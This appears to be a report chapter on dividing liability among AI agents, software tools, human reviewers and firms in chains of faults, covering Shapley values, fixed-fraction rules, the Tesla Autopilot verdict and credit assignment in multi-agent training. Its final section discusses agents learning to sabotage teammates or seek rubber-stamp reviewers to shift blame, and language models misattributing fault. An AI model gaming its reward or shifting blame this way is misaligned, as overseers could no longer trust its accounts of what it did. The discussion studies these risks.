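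The other orders make more sense if a fault is a way of responding rather than an event. R restores backups without checking their dates, and C refunds any payment that has no order. Both agents can have these habits and do no harm on an evening when nothing goes wrong. Firms should therefore describe the reference behaviour as a response, such as "checks the date before restoring a backup".

Sometimes the earlier error entirely causes the later one. Suppose R did check the date, but M had reported the wrong time for the attack, so that a careful agent would have chosen the same backup. R has followed its reference behaviour and is not responsible for any of the harm. M alone is responsible for the 30, and M and C split the 48, which brings M's total share to 66 and C's to 24.

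### Sequential liability games

Ferey and Dehez call a harm table of this kind a sequential liability game. Its Shapley value is easy to calculate, because the party that directly caused each loss splits it equally with everyone earlier in the chain:

- M pays 12 + 30/2 + 48/3 = 43
- R pays 30/2 + 48/3 = 31
- C pays 48/3 = 16

M bears part of every later loss because none would have happened without its fault. C bears no part of the first two losses because they happened before it acted.

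These shares are the only ones that allocate the full loss and meet two conditions. First, no party's charge depends on the size of the losses that came before its own fault. Second, a party whose fault causes no immediate loss pays the same as the next party in the chain. If the 48 were the only loss, M, R and C would each pay 16. When R's loss of 30 is added, C still pays 16, so M and R split the remaining 62 and pay 31 each. When M's loss of 12 is added, R still pays 31 and C still pays 16, so M pays the remaining 43.

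An investigator needs only three figures for this chain, one for each immediate loss, and the company's accounts may already contain them. But this works only if each fault depends on the one before it. Ferey and Dehez give asbestos as an exception, because several employers may expose a worker in turn, and removing one exposure doesn't stop the later ones from adding to the risk.

Ferey and Dehez also use these games to explain the two steps in the Restatement (Third). The jury first divides the damage into parts according to which set of people caused each part, then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part. In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver carelessly hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The driver alone pays for the injuries the passenger would have suffered with the door shut. The driver and the car's manufacturer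 share the rest in percentages the jury chooses. Ferey and Dehez show that this division is a weighted Shapley value, with the percentages as weights.

Skipping the first step can make a party pay for harm it didn't cause. If a jury found C 60% responsible for the shop's whole loss, C would owe 54, more than the 48 its fault added.

### Fixed-fraction rules

A simpler approach is to set the initiator's share in advance. In *Sharing Sequentially Triggered Losses*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko (2024) ask whether the party that starts a chain (the initiator) should pay only for the harm it does directly or also for some of the losses it triggers. Under their fixed-fraction rules, the party that directly causes a later loss pays a fraction λ of it, and the initiator pays the rest. The initiator also pays in full for the loss it causes directly.

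| λ | M | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each pays its own immediate loss) | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| 1/2 | 51 | 15 | 24 |
| 0 (the initiator pays everything) | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Van den Brink, Gavilán and colleagues (2026), in *Position values and fixed-fraction rules for rooted tree cost allocation problems*, restate the axioms behind these rules. Three of them are familiar: full allocation, additivity and no negative charges. The others concern the length of the chain:

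- Adding a party at the end that causes no loss doesn't change anyone else's charge.
- If a longer chain shares the same final loss, no existing party's charge rises.
- Two neighbouring parties can't lower their combined charge by merging into one.

The merging condition explains why middle parties pay nothing towards later losses. Suppose the only loss is 1 and occurs at the end of the chain. With two parties, the initiator pays 1 − λ and the last party pays λ. With three parties paying a, b and c, the condition requires a + b ≤ 1 − λ and b + c ≤ λ. Adding these gives a + 2b + c ≤ 1. But a + b + c = 1, so b must be zero.

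The Shapley value fails this condition. It assigns M and R a total of 74 if they are listed separately but 66 if they are listed as one party, so a firm that supplied both could shift 8 to C by listing them together. With λ at one half, their total is 66 either way.

Van den Brink and colleagues object that middle parties clearly do contribute to the final loss. Under a fixed-fraction rule, R pays nothing towards the 48, although C would have had nothing to refund if R had restored the right backup. They therefore add a second number, the middle party's share of the final loss in a chain of three. If λ is one half and the middle party's share is one third, the charges are the same as under the Shapley value. If both are one half, M and R pay 39 each and C pays 12. For longer chains, their rule reduces the existing shares of a final loss by the same percentage whenever another party joins,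 so the firms don't have to renegotiate.

Making the party that fails first pay for the whole loss can lead to too much precaution. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, study chains in which one party's failure makes every later party fail. They construct cases where almost the whole loss comes at the end of the chain and whichever party fails first owes all of it. If the loss is 100 and there are ten parties, each may spend nearly 100 on precautions, for a total of almost 1,000.

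Their solution charges the first party to fail only for the difference its failure made. Suppose a translation agent misses a deadline, which costs 20 and makes a publishing agent miss its own, which costs 80. Even with an on-time translation and efficient precautions, the publishing agent would have missed its deadline one time in ten. The translation agent then owes 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 92, and the publishing agent owes the remaining 8 because it might have failed anyway. Calculating these charges requires knowing how reliable each party would be with efficient precautions, whereas a fixed-fraction rule requires only λ and the losses.

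### Choosing where the damage goes next

In some chains, each party chooses who is harmed next. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* models a network in which a shock forces one agent to cancel a commitment, the agent relying on that commitment must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the damage reaches an end customer.

Suppose a scheduling agent, S, loses computing capacity and must drop one of two jobs. Dropping a customer's report causes 30 units of harm and no further failures. Dropping a data feed causes agent B only 10 units of harm, but B then cannot deliver to agent D, which adds 25, and D cannot deliver to a customer, which adds 40, for a total of 75.

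| What S pays for | If it drops the report | If it drops the data feed | What S drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct loss only | 30 | 10 | Data feed |
| An equal share with the other agents on the path | 30 | 25 | Data feed |
| Two thirds of the total loss | 20 | 50 | Report |

Only the last rule leads S to choose the path with the lower total. An agent that always pays the same fraction of the total lowers its own charge by lowering the total. Any fraction above zero would work, as long as it doesn't depend on which path the agents choose.

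The paper proves that charging each agent a fixed fraction of the total is the only rule that meets four conditions in networks where no agent between the source and the customers is on every path. The conditions are that the agents always end up on a cheapest path, charges depend only on losses that actually happened, no two agents can gain jointly when one changes its choice, and doubling every loss doubles every charge. A line such as M, R, C has only one path, so other rules also meet the conditions there.

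The paper sets the fractions by giving each path equal weight and dividing that weight equally among the agents on it, excluding the end customers. S is alone on one path and shares the other with B and D, so its fraction is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and B and D have 1/6 each. These fractions are also the Shapley values of a game in which a group's score is the proportion of paths that use only its members. The score is 1/2 for S alone, stays at 1/2 if only B or only D joins S, and rises to 1 when both do.

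The drawback is that B and D each pay 5 when S drops the report, even though the damage never reached them. This violates the null-party condition, and a supplier might reasonably refuse to sign such a contract. The paper treats these payments as a form of solidarity, and proves that in some networks no rule based only on actual losses can both lead agents to choose the cheapest path and charge only the agents on it. A rule could do both by charging each agent for the extra cost of its detour, but someone would have to estimate losses on paths that nobody took.

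In a simulated supply network with 90 agents that could be liable, total losses were about 50% higher when agents were charged only for direct losses than when they were charged fixed fractions. Fixed fractions lowered the average charge for 74 of the agents. Well-connected hubs tended to do worse under fixed fractions because they were on many paths and, under the direct-loss rule, had been able to choose a cheap contract to cancel. The losses were random numbers, so the 50% is not a forecast for real pipelines.

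The method also assumes that all of an agent's choices take the same effort. If S had to spend 40 of its own money to save the system 45, it would refuse, because its charge would fall by only 30.

### When the last party could have stopped it

The same problem arises when the last party in a chain could stop the damage cheaply. Suppose C could have avoided the loss of 48 by spending 18 to match the payments with the courier's records. Path counting gives each of the three agents in the line an equal share of the total.

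| Rule | M | R | C | C's charge falls if it checks by | Does C check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator pays everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shapley value | 43 | 31 | 16 | 16 | No |
| Equal fractions of the total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16 | No |
| Fixed fraction, λ = 1/2 | 51 | 15 | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| Each pays its own immediate loss | 12 | 30 | 48 | 48 | Yes |

A due-care standard doesn't necessarily help. When parties choose at the same time, each can expect the others to meet an efficient standard, and so expects to bear the loss alone if it is careless. But C acts after M and R have already been careless, so it knows that they will share the 48. Under the Shapley value, C would owe 16 if it skipped the check, which is less than the 18 it would spend on checking. C would check only if at least one of M and R had erred despite taking due care, because skipping the check would then leave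 it owing 24 if one of them had, and the whole 48 if both had.

This is the main argument for charging the last party most. By the time C acts, M and R have already acted, so only C's charge can still affect the outcome. C can also see that the orders are missing, which M could not. Railway was in a similar position at PocketOS, where a delay on deletions would have prevented most of the loss whatever the agent did. Charging C up to 48 would still be an acceptable judgment, and Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing among acceptable judgments by the incentives they create. The check would be worthwhile only if C's share of the 48 were above 37.5%.

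One argument against this is that a check may look cheap only in hindsight. If only one in ten batches of unmatched payments comes from a lost database, and C can't tell which, C would have to spend 180 on checks to save 48.

Holding the last party liable for all the harm it could have prevented also ignores the earlier causes. In *Alpha Navigation*, an American case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a careless crew let their ship catch fire at a dock, and the dock's operator carelessly sent it away before the fire was out. The court held the operator liable for all the further damage. The Restatement's notes criticise the ruling because the crew's negligence was also a cause of that damage.

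Upstream parties may also take less care if each agent pays only its own immediate loss. M would then owe 12 for a false alarm, although the alarm costs 12 + 30 + 18 = 60 in total even when C checks. M would turn down a precaution costing 15 because it would save M only 12, even though it would also save the others 48.

The check's cost of 18 is easy to overlook because a successful check removes the 48 from the harm table, and the table doesn't include the cost of the check. C would then pay every time to prevent harm from M's and R's faults. A contract can correct this by letting C recover the 18 from them. If M and R split both the 30 and the 18 equally, M owes 36 and R owes 24. C can still owe most or all of the 48 if it skips a worthwhile check, and M and R still have to pay when C's check succeeds.

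## The share of the human reviewer

H is in much the same position as the customer agent in the online shop, since both come last, after the other parts' errors. H's last-in charge was 90 and H's Shapley share was 36. Both figures compare H with a perfect reviewer, who reads every line and catches every error the screen shows.

Almost any rule that makes this comparison will assign the reviewer a large share of the responsibility. A bad payment that leaves the company has passed the reviewer, so the missed check is a necessary cause of every loss the reviewer could have foreseen. Only a rule that adds the reviewer's fault first, such as the first-in charge, excuses the reviewer.

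The comparison also leaves out the reviewer's successes. Suppose 1,000 bad payments reach a reviewer in a year and the reviewer stops 950. The other 50 cause all the losses. A perfect reviewer would have stopped each of them, and none of the 50 harm tables shows that this reviewer stopped 95% of the bad payments.

### A reviewer with ten minutes

Suppose H has ten minutes to approve a batch of 300 payments, or two seconds for each. A conscientious reviewer with that workload and screen would stop, on average, only 40% of the payments a perfect reviewer would stop. H approved the batch without reading it and is still at fault, but the reference behaviour is now that of the conscientious reviewer, which is much less demanding than perfect review.

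Only the rows of the harm table in which H follows the reference behaviour can change. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

- With T and A at fault, a perfect reviewer cuts the loss from 120 to 30, saving 90. The realistic reviewer saves 0.4 × 90 = 36, which leaves 84.
- With only A at fault, a perfect reviewer cuts the loss from 48 to 12, saving 36. The realistic reviewer saves 0.4 × 36 = 14.4, which leaves 33.6.

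The interaction terms follow by subtraction, as before.

| Interaction term | Perfect reviewer | Realistic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 12 | 33.6 |
| T and A | 18 | 84 − 33.6 = 50.4 |
| A and H | 36 | 48 − 33.6 = 14.4 |
| T, A and H | 54 | 120 − 33.6 − 50.4 − 14.4 = 21.6 |

Splitting each term equally gives the new Shapley shares:

- T pays 50.4/2 + 21.6/3 = 32.4
- A pays 33.6 + 50.4/2 + 14.4/2 + 21.6/3 = 73.2
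- H pays 14.4/2 + 21.6/3 = 14.4

H's last-in charge falls from 90 to 36. Under the Shapley value, H's charge falls by 21.6. A's rises by 16.2 and T's by 5.4, although neither A nor T determined how long H had to read 300 payments.

The 40% is an assumption, and a real company would have to measure its own. It could plant known bad payments in ordinary batches, give the batches to reviewers it trusts to make an effort, and count how many of the planted payments they stop. With 100 planted payments, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and an error of that size would change H's share by about $1,800. The planted payments should be about as rare as real errors, because reviewers who expect to find something will look harder.

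### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.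 The presidential commission that investigated also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design.

The dispute is over whom to compare the operators with, since Elish doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. Operators who left the pumps running would probably have prevented most of the damage, so compared with them, the last-in charge is very large. The charge could be close to zero if the comparison is with careful operators, who might also have shut off the pumps after reading the same misleading instruments.

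Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage. It shows how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens or how much of the blame the operator deserves.

### What each side should have known

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) divides responsibility according to what each side could be expected to know. It considers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a person. It compares such a system with one in which the person decides every case. An error is avoidable if the person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise.

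| Error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | Yes | The human |

If an error was inevitable and the AI didn't flag the case, flagging it would have changed nothing, so under the rules in earlier sections, a last-in charge or a Shapley share for the failure to flag would be zero. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility anyway, because they think an AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error. This is a judgment about conduct, closer to culpability than to causal contribution.

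A test of the method used a system for detecting pneumonia and 5,863 chest X-rays. The system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI hadn't flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had flagged. Responsibility for 156 of the 158 errors therefore fell on the AI and the designer of the flagging. However, a stronger image-recognition model took the doctor's place, so these numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence of how well doctors supervise AI.

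A designer could easily exploit the method by having the AI flag everything, which would make the human responsible for every error that a person working alone would also have made. The payment pipeline comes close to this, since every payment goes to H. The definition also doesn't specify how much time the person working alone would have, which matters because H might miss most bad payments in ten minutes but very few in a day.

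A second test, on grading school essays, used a stricter comparison. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin replaced one of two human graders with GPT-4 and measured how closely the combined scores agreed with the correct ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they put the system's blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. Two human graders wouldn't have agreed perfectly with the correct scores either, so part of the 0.522 is not due to using GPT-4.

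### How people blame humans and AI

Experiments suggest that people don't automatically blame the human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

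| Story | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

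When one party only asked for money and the other decided to hack, participants mostly blamed the one that decided to hack. But they blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. Blame scores for deciding to hack were 94 for a human and 74 for an AI, and scores for making the innocent request were 50 for a human and 26 for an AI.

The human's ratings also depended on who or what else was in the story. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the human had only asked for money, this lowered the human's rating as a cause from 51 to 25 and for blame from 50 to 28, although the human had done the same thing in both versions. Adding a developer who had failed to run security tests also lowered the human's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

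A firm arguing over H's share would therefore have reason to care how many other components appear in the account of what happened. The experiments don't show how people would judge H, because no story included a reviewer who approved a bad action. The closest was the version with the careless developer, in which the human left the AI unsupervised.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has assigned percentages of responsibility in a case of this kind. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

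The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which allowed the main claims to go to trial, describes how McGee had been supervising the car. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

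McGee admitted that he could have prevented the crash by watching the road. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. The federal road-safety regulator had found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use made drivers more likely to trust it. But one of the victims' experts conceded that no study showed that Tesla drivers using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than drivers without such systems.

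In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The damages before this division were $59 million for the death and $70 million for the injuries, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% of the $129 million was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

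The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed.

If a better safeguard would have prevented the crash, as the victims argued, the crash was a joint-necessity harm like the forged invoice, and the Shapley shares would be 50% each. A weighted Shapley value gives the jury's division if McGee's weight is about twice Tesla's. The jury wasn't applying a formula, but it assigned more fault to McGee, the supervisor, while still holding Tesla partly responsible as the company that designed the supervision.

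### Vigilance and checks that cannot work

Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash in its motion to overturn the verdict. It argued that any safety feature may make a few drivers reckless while protecting many others, so holding the manufacturer liable for the reckless ones would discourage new features. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that extra safeguards have risks of their own. For example, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car brake for something that isn't there and get hit from behind.

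There is a similar argument for charging H heavily. H is the last person who can stop a bad payment, and a reviewer who expects to be charged little for missing one may stop checking.

But a reviewer's incentive to make an effort depends on how much the charge changes with that effort, and the size of the charge can be a poor guide to this. Suppose H stops nothing but could stop 40% of what a perfect reviewer would. If the reference is a perfect reviewer, that improvement cuts H's Shapley share from 36 to 21.6. If the reference is the realistic reviewer, it cuts the share from 14.4 to zero. The share falls by 14.4 either way, so the incentive is the same. The lower reference removes only the charge for errors that H had no realistic chance of catching.

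Holding the reviewer to a reference level weakens vigilance beyond that level. If the reference is 40%, a reviewer who could stop 60% of harms with more effort gains nothing by stopping more than 40%. Setting the reference too low would therefore be a serious mistake, which is a reason to measure it carefully and to measure it again when the screen or the workload changes.

Comparing H with a perfect reviewer gives the designers a bad incentive. Without a reviewer, the same four payments would go out, and T would pay 36 and A 84. Under the perfect reference, adding H reduces T's share to 27 and A's to 57. T's supplier therefore saves 9 and A's developer 27 by having a person click "approve", even if that person has no time to read anything. Under the realistic reference, the two firms save only 14.4 in total, and they would save nothing if the reviewer couldn't be expected to stop anything.

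### Who sets the workload

Under the realistic reference, T and A still bear 21.6 more because H had only ten minutes. If H's employer set that limit, it seems fairer to assign the 21.6 to the employer.

One way is to keep the share of 36 for the review as a whole and divide it between H and the employer. The employer set the workload before H opened the batch, so its decision is counted first. That decision alone would have let through 60% of what a perfect reviewer would stop, so the employer's share is 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 and H's is the other 14.4. If H had done as well as a conscientious reviewer could in ten minutes, H's share would be zero and the employer's would still be 21.6.

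Another way is to add the employer as a fourth party, whose reference behaviour is to set a workload that allows perfect review, and then average over all orderings of the four parties.

| Treatment of the workload | T | A | H | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare H with a perfect reviewer | 27 | 57 | 36 | – |
| Treat the workload as a background condition | 32.4 | 73.2 | 14.4 | – |
| Charge the employer for the difference | 27 | 57 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
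| List the employer as a fourth party | 29.7 | 63.3 | 20.7 | 6.3 |

The employer pays only 6.3 as a fourth party because H didn't read the batch at all, so more time alone would not have reduced the harm. This assumes H would not have read it even with a whole day. If H gave up because the task was hopeless, the workload also caused H's fault, and the employer should pay most or all of the 36.

The cost of a lighter workload also affects whether the employer should bear the difference. Suppose T fails 10% of the time and A 5%, as before, and both meet their standards. The errors H could see would then cost an average of $2,070 a batch if nobody stopped them. Giving H enough time to stop 80% of them instead of 40% would save $828 a batch. If the extra time costs $500, the employer should provide it.

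As with H's own care, Shapley charges alone would give the employer too little reason to provide the extra time, but a due-care standard for the workload would give it enough. If the extra time cost $1,000, ten minutes would be the better choice. The workload would then be a reasonable background condition, and T and A would have no good reason to object to the charges of 32.4 and 73.2, since care by either one would have made up for the limits of H's review.

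The employer doesn't always control the reviewer's workload. A's developer might have designed the screen that hides the account numbers of small payments, or sold the pipeline on the promise that one person could approve 300 payments in ten minutes. In the Tesla case, the company decided how easily a driver could turn Autopilot back on after a strikeout. A contract should set separate standards for the reviewer and for whoever decides the batch size, the time allowed and the information on the screen. The log should record all three for every batch, along with how long the reviewer had the batch open.

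## AI agents and tools that cannot pay

A reviewer who expects to pay for missed errors has a reason to look harder. T and A can't respond this way, because software has no money to lose. A share assigned to software can affect future harm only if the software's owner pays it and then changes the software to avoid paying again, or if a developer uses it as a signal when training the model.

### Passing the share to an owner

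*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, so nobody can sue it. The paper compares this with injuries caused by animals, where the victim sues the owner or keeper. Finding the right person to sue can be harder with AI. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several smaller agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The copyright holders can't sue any of the agents, and a general request for a report gives them little evidence against the user.

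Firms that already deal with one another can avoid this problem by contract. T's supplier can agree to pay whatever share the chosen rule assigns to T, which was $27,000 in the payment case. The supplier then has a reason to update its records more often, and can raise its price if covering the risk costs more than expected.

The company needs only one such contract for each component. If A's developer rents its model from another firm, the company claims A's $57,000 from the developer. The developer then recovers whatever its own contract with the model provider allows and bears the rest. The company doesn't have to find out whether the model or the developer's instructions led A to skip its check.

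Software suppliers often cap their liability, for example at one year's fees. If T's supplier charges $10,000 a year and has such a cap, it pays $10,000 of T's $27,000 share and the company bears the other $17,000. The cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to improve T, because it would still pay $10,000 if better records cut T's share to $15,000.

Roman law limited liability in a similar way. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. According to Mukherjee and Chang, creditors could claim in full from a master who had ordered a transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if the slave had made the deal while managing it. The modern equivalent would be a deposit for each agent, set aside to pay claims arising from its actions. A deposit of $20,000 would cover about a third of A's share, and owners would probably choose small deposits if nobody set a minimum.

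### Free and untraceable components

Suppose T is a free, open-source tool. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and volunteers who earn nothing from it could hardly agree to pay $27,000 for one bad batch.

The firm that installed T is the natural party to take over its share, because that firm could have tested the tool, paid someone to maintain it or chosen another. Leaving T off the list would raise A's share to 75 and H's to 45, although neither chose T. The reference behaviour should then be that of a careful installer, not a perfect tool. An installer that made every sensible check and still could not have found the stale records is not at fault.

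Sometimes an agent finds and connects a tool by itself, or receives a message from an agent whose owner nobody can identify. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that in a system of independent agents there may be no traceable causal link between a decision and any particular human. It adds that one can still trace behaviour to its source if the agents' promises about what they will do are specified in enough detail. A written reference behaviour can serve as such a promise and help show which component went wrong, but it doesn't identify anyone who will pay, so the contract also needs a default. A simple default is that whoever connects a component, or runs the agent that connects it, is responsible for that component unless another firm has accepted its share.

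### Difference rewards

The training route works without money. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores an agent's behaviour and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The simplest score for a team is its overall result, but this can penalise good work. Suppose an AI agent replaces H in the payment case and reads every line of the batch. T's and A's faults still cost 30, so the reviewing agent scores −30 even though it did its job perfectly.

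Difference rewards correct this by comparing the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had done something else. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) attributes the method to Wolpert and Tumer (2001), who replaced one agent's action with a fixed default. With G for the team's score,

difference reward of i = G(what happened) − G(the same, but with i's action replaced by the default)

If G is minus the harm and the default is the reference behaviour, an agent's difference reward equals minus its last-in charge. The reviewing agent gets 0 if it reads everything and −90 if it reads nothing while T and A are at fault. The rewards of T, A and the reviewing agent would total −282 for a loss of 120. Nobody has to pay these amounts, so training keeps the strong incentive of last-in charges without overcharging anyone.

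When either fault is enough to cause the harm, as with the leaked file, both agents get 0 and neither learns anything from the episode. Training partly overcomes this because agents vary their behaviour between episodes, and whenever one agent withholds the file, the other scores −100 for posting it. But if each agent posts the file 99% of the time, an agent that posts it will receive that penalty in only one episode in a hundred.

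Some methods for language models remove the agent altogether instead of substituting a default. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses removal because it needs only a few extra evaluations, whereas Shapley credit requires scoring many subsets of agents. Removing the agent that writes the final answer would leave no answer to score, so the method gives that agent a different signal.

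### SHARP

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes Shapley credit as generalising these comparisons. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) introduced SHARP, which is named after Shapley credit but calculates something simpler.

SHARP trains one language model to play every role in a team. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

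- whether the team's final answer was correct (weight 0.9)
- the agent's own credit (weight 0.9)
- how many of the agent's tool calls were valid (weight 0.1)

SHARP calculates a worker's credit by masking its contribution and checking whether the final answer changes between right and wrong. The credit is 1 if the answer is right only with the contribution, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

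The paper gives the full Shapley formula but treats the exact calculation as intractable, so SHARP masks one worker at a time instead. This is a marginal calculation, like a last-in charge. If two workers both find the fact the answer depends on, SHARP gives them no credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each half.

SHARP scored an average of 32.56 across four sets of questions, about 6% higher than the best rival method, MATPO, which scored 30.81. The 14.05% improvement over multi-agent systems that the paper reports is relative to the average of four rivals. The paper also reports separate tests of the planner's credit and the workers' credit on one of the four sets.

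| Who received individual credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Planner and workers | 50.76% |

This set had only 200 test questions, so the small differences in the middle rows mean little. The share of worker calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining 83% or so made no difference. The paper suggests that many of those calls were redundant, but masking one worker at a time can't distinguish a useless worker from one whose finding another worker duplicated.

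Calculating the credit roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

One of the paper's examples shows how a blame signal can penalize good work. A team of agents was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and one worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. With this report, the team's answer was marked wrong. Without it, the planner relied on Thomas Jefferson's later politics and the answer was marked right, so the paper classes the worker as harmful. Training on that signal would make such accurate reports less common.

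### Exact Shapley credit

Exact Shapley credit is practical to compute when a team's output is just a collection of its members' claims. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find contradictions in a large set of documents. The value of any subset of agents is the score of the claims they made, so the value of every subset can be calculated from one run, without replays. Agents that report the same finding share the credit for it, and an agent that makes a wrong claim is penalized for it.

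The table shows precision (the percentage of reported contradictions that were real) and F1, which also accounts for how many contradictions the team missed.

| Training signal | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| The team's score | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
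| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Agents trained on their own success or on the team's score reported more contradictions, and far more of those reports were wrong. This is good evidence that penalizing each agent for its own errors reduces those errors. The evidence for the Shapley value in particular is weaker, because the comparison includes no difference reward. The reward also included the team's score and passed some credit to agents whose messages a finding cited. With eight agents, the gain in F1 over no training was also small.

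*Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies Shapley shares to language-model agents that each pursue their own reward. The agents bargain over how to redistribute rewards according to their contributions.

### A proposal for rewards and blame

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, the November 2025 proposal that divides credit by Shapley value when a team succeeds, handles a failure by looking for the first harmful message. It pairs that message with a better alternative, so that training can teach the model to prefer the alternative. Shapley shares would show little about what went wrong, because a failed run scores zero and the shares would have to add up to zero. The method judges later messages separately, so an agent that tries to repair the damage can still get credit.

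The paper is theoretical and leaves testing for later, but two problems with its failure method are already apparent. First, in the payment case, the first harmful message is T's outdated record, so the training pair would correct T, although only A could have stopped all four payments. Second, the method finds the first error by binary search, repeatedly halving the part of the log where the error might be, which is reliable only if the run never recovers after going wrong. The proposal explicitly allows for repairs, and if one agent repairs an error and another then makes a new one, the search could stop at either error.

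### Agents that learn to shift blame

An agent that learns from blame can improve its score by causing less harm or by making the harm look like someone else's. Under the Shapley value, an agent can gain from sabotage if it gets a large enough share of the smaller total. Suppose either of two agents could complete a task worth 100 on its own, so each gets 50. If one disables the other, then completes the task for a score of only 90, it gets all 90. This contradicts the 2025 proposal's argument that agents can't gain from sabotage because it shrinks the total they share.

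Adding H, a reviewer who approves everything, similarly shifts blame away from A by lowering its Shapley share from 84 to 57. An agent trained on its Shapley share could therefore learn to seek approval from careless reviewers. An agent trained on a difference reward would have no such incentive, because A's last-in charge is 120 with or without H.

Asking the agents who was at fault is not a safe substitute. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in a chain for a missing document in 95% of episodes, regardless of where the fault occurred. The paper tested and rejected the explanation that agents were excusing themselves. GPT-4.1 Mini's accusations carried only 0.046 bits of the roughly 2.3 bits of information needed to identify the right agent, while Claude's carried 0.715 bits. Training agents on accusations like GPT-4.1 Mini's would mostly punish whichever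 agent came first.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, found a related problem when they had language models act as outside judges of simulated industrial accidents that were nobody's fault. The models named a culprit every time, even though they were told they could answer "none".

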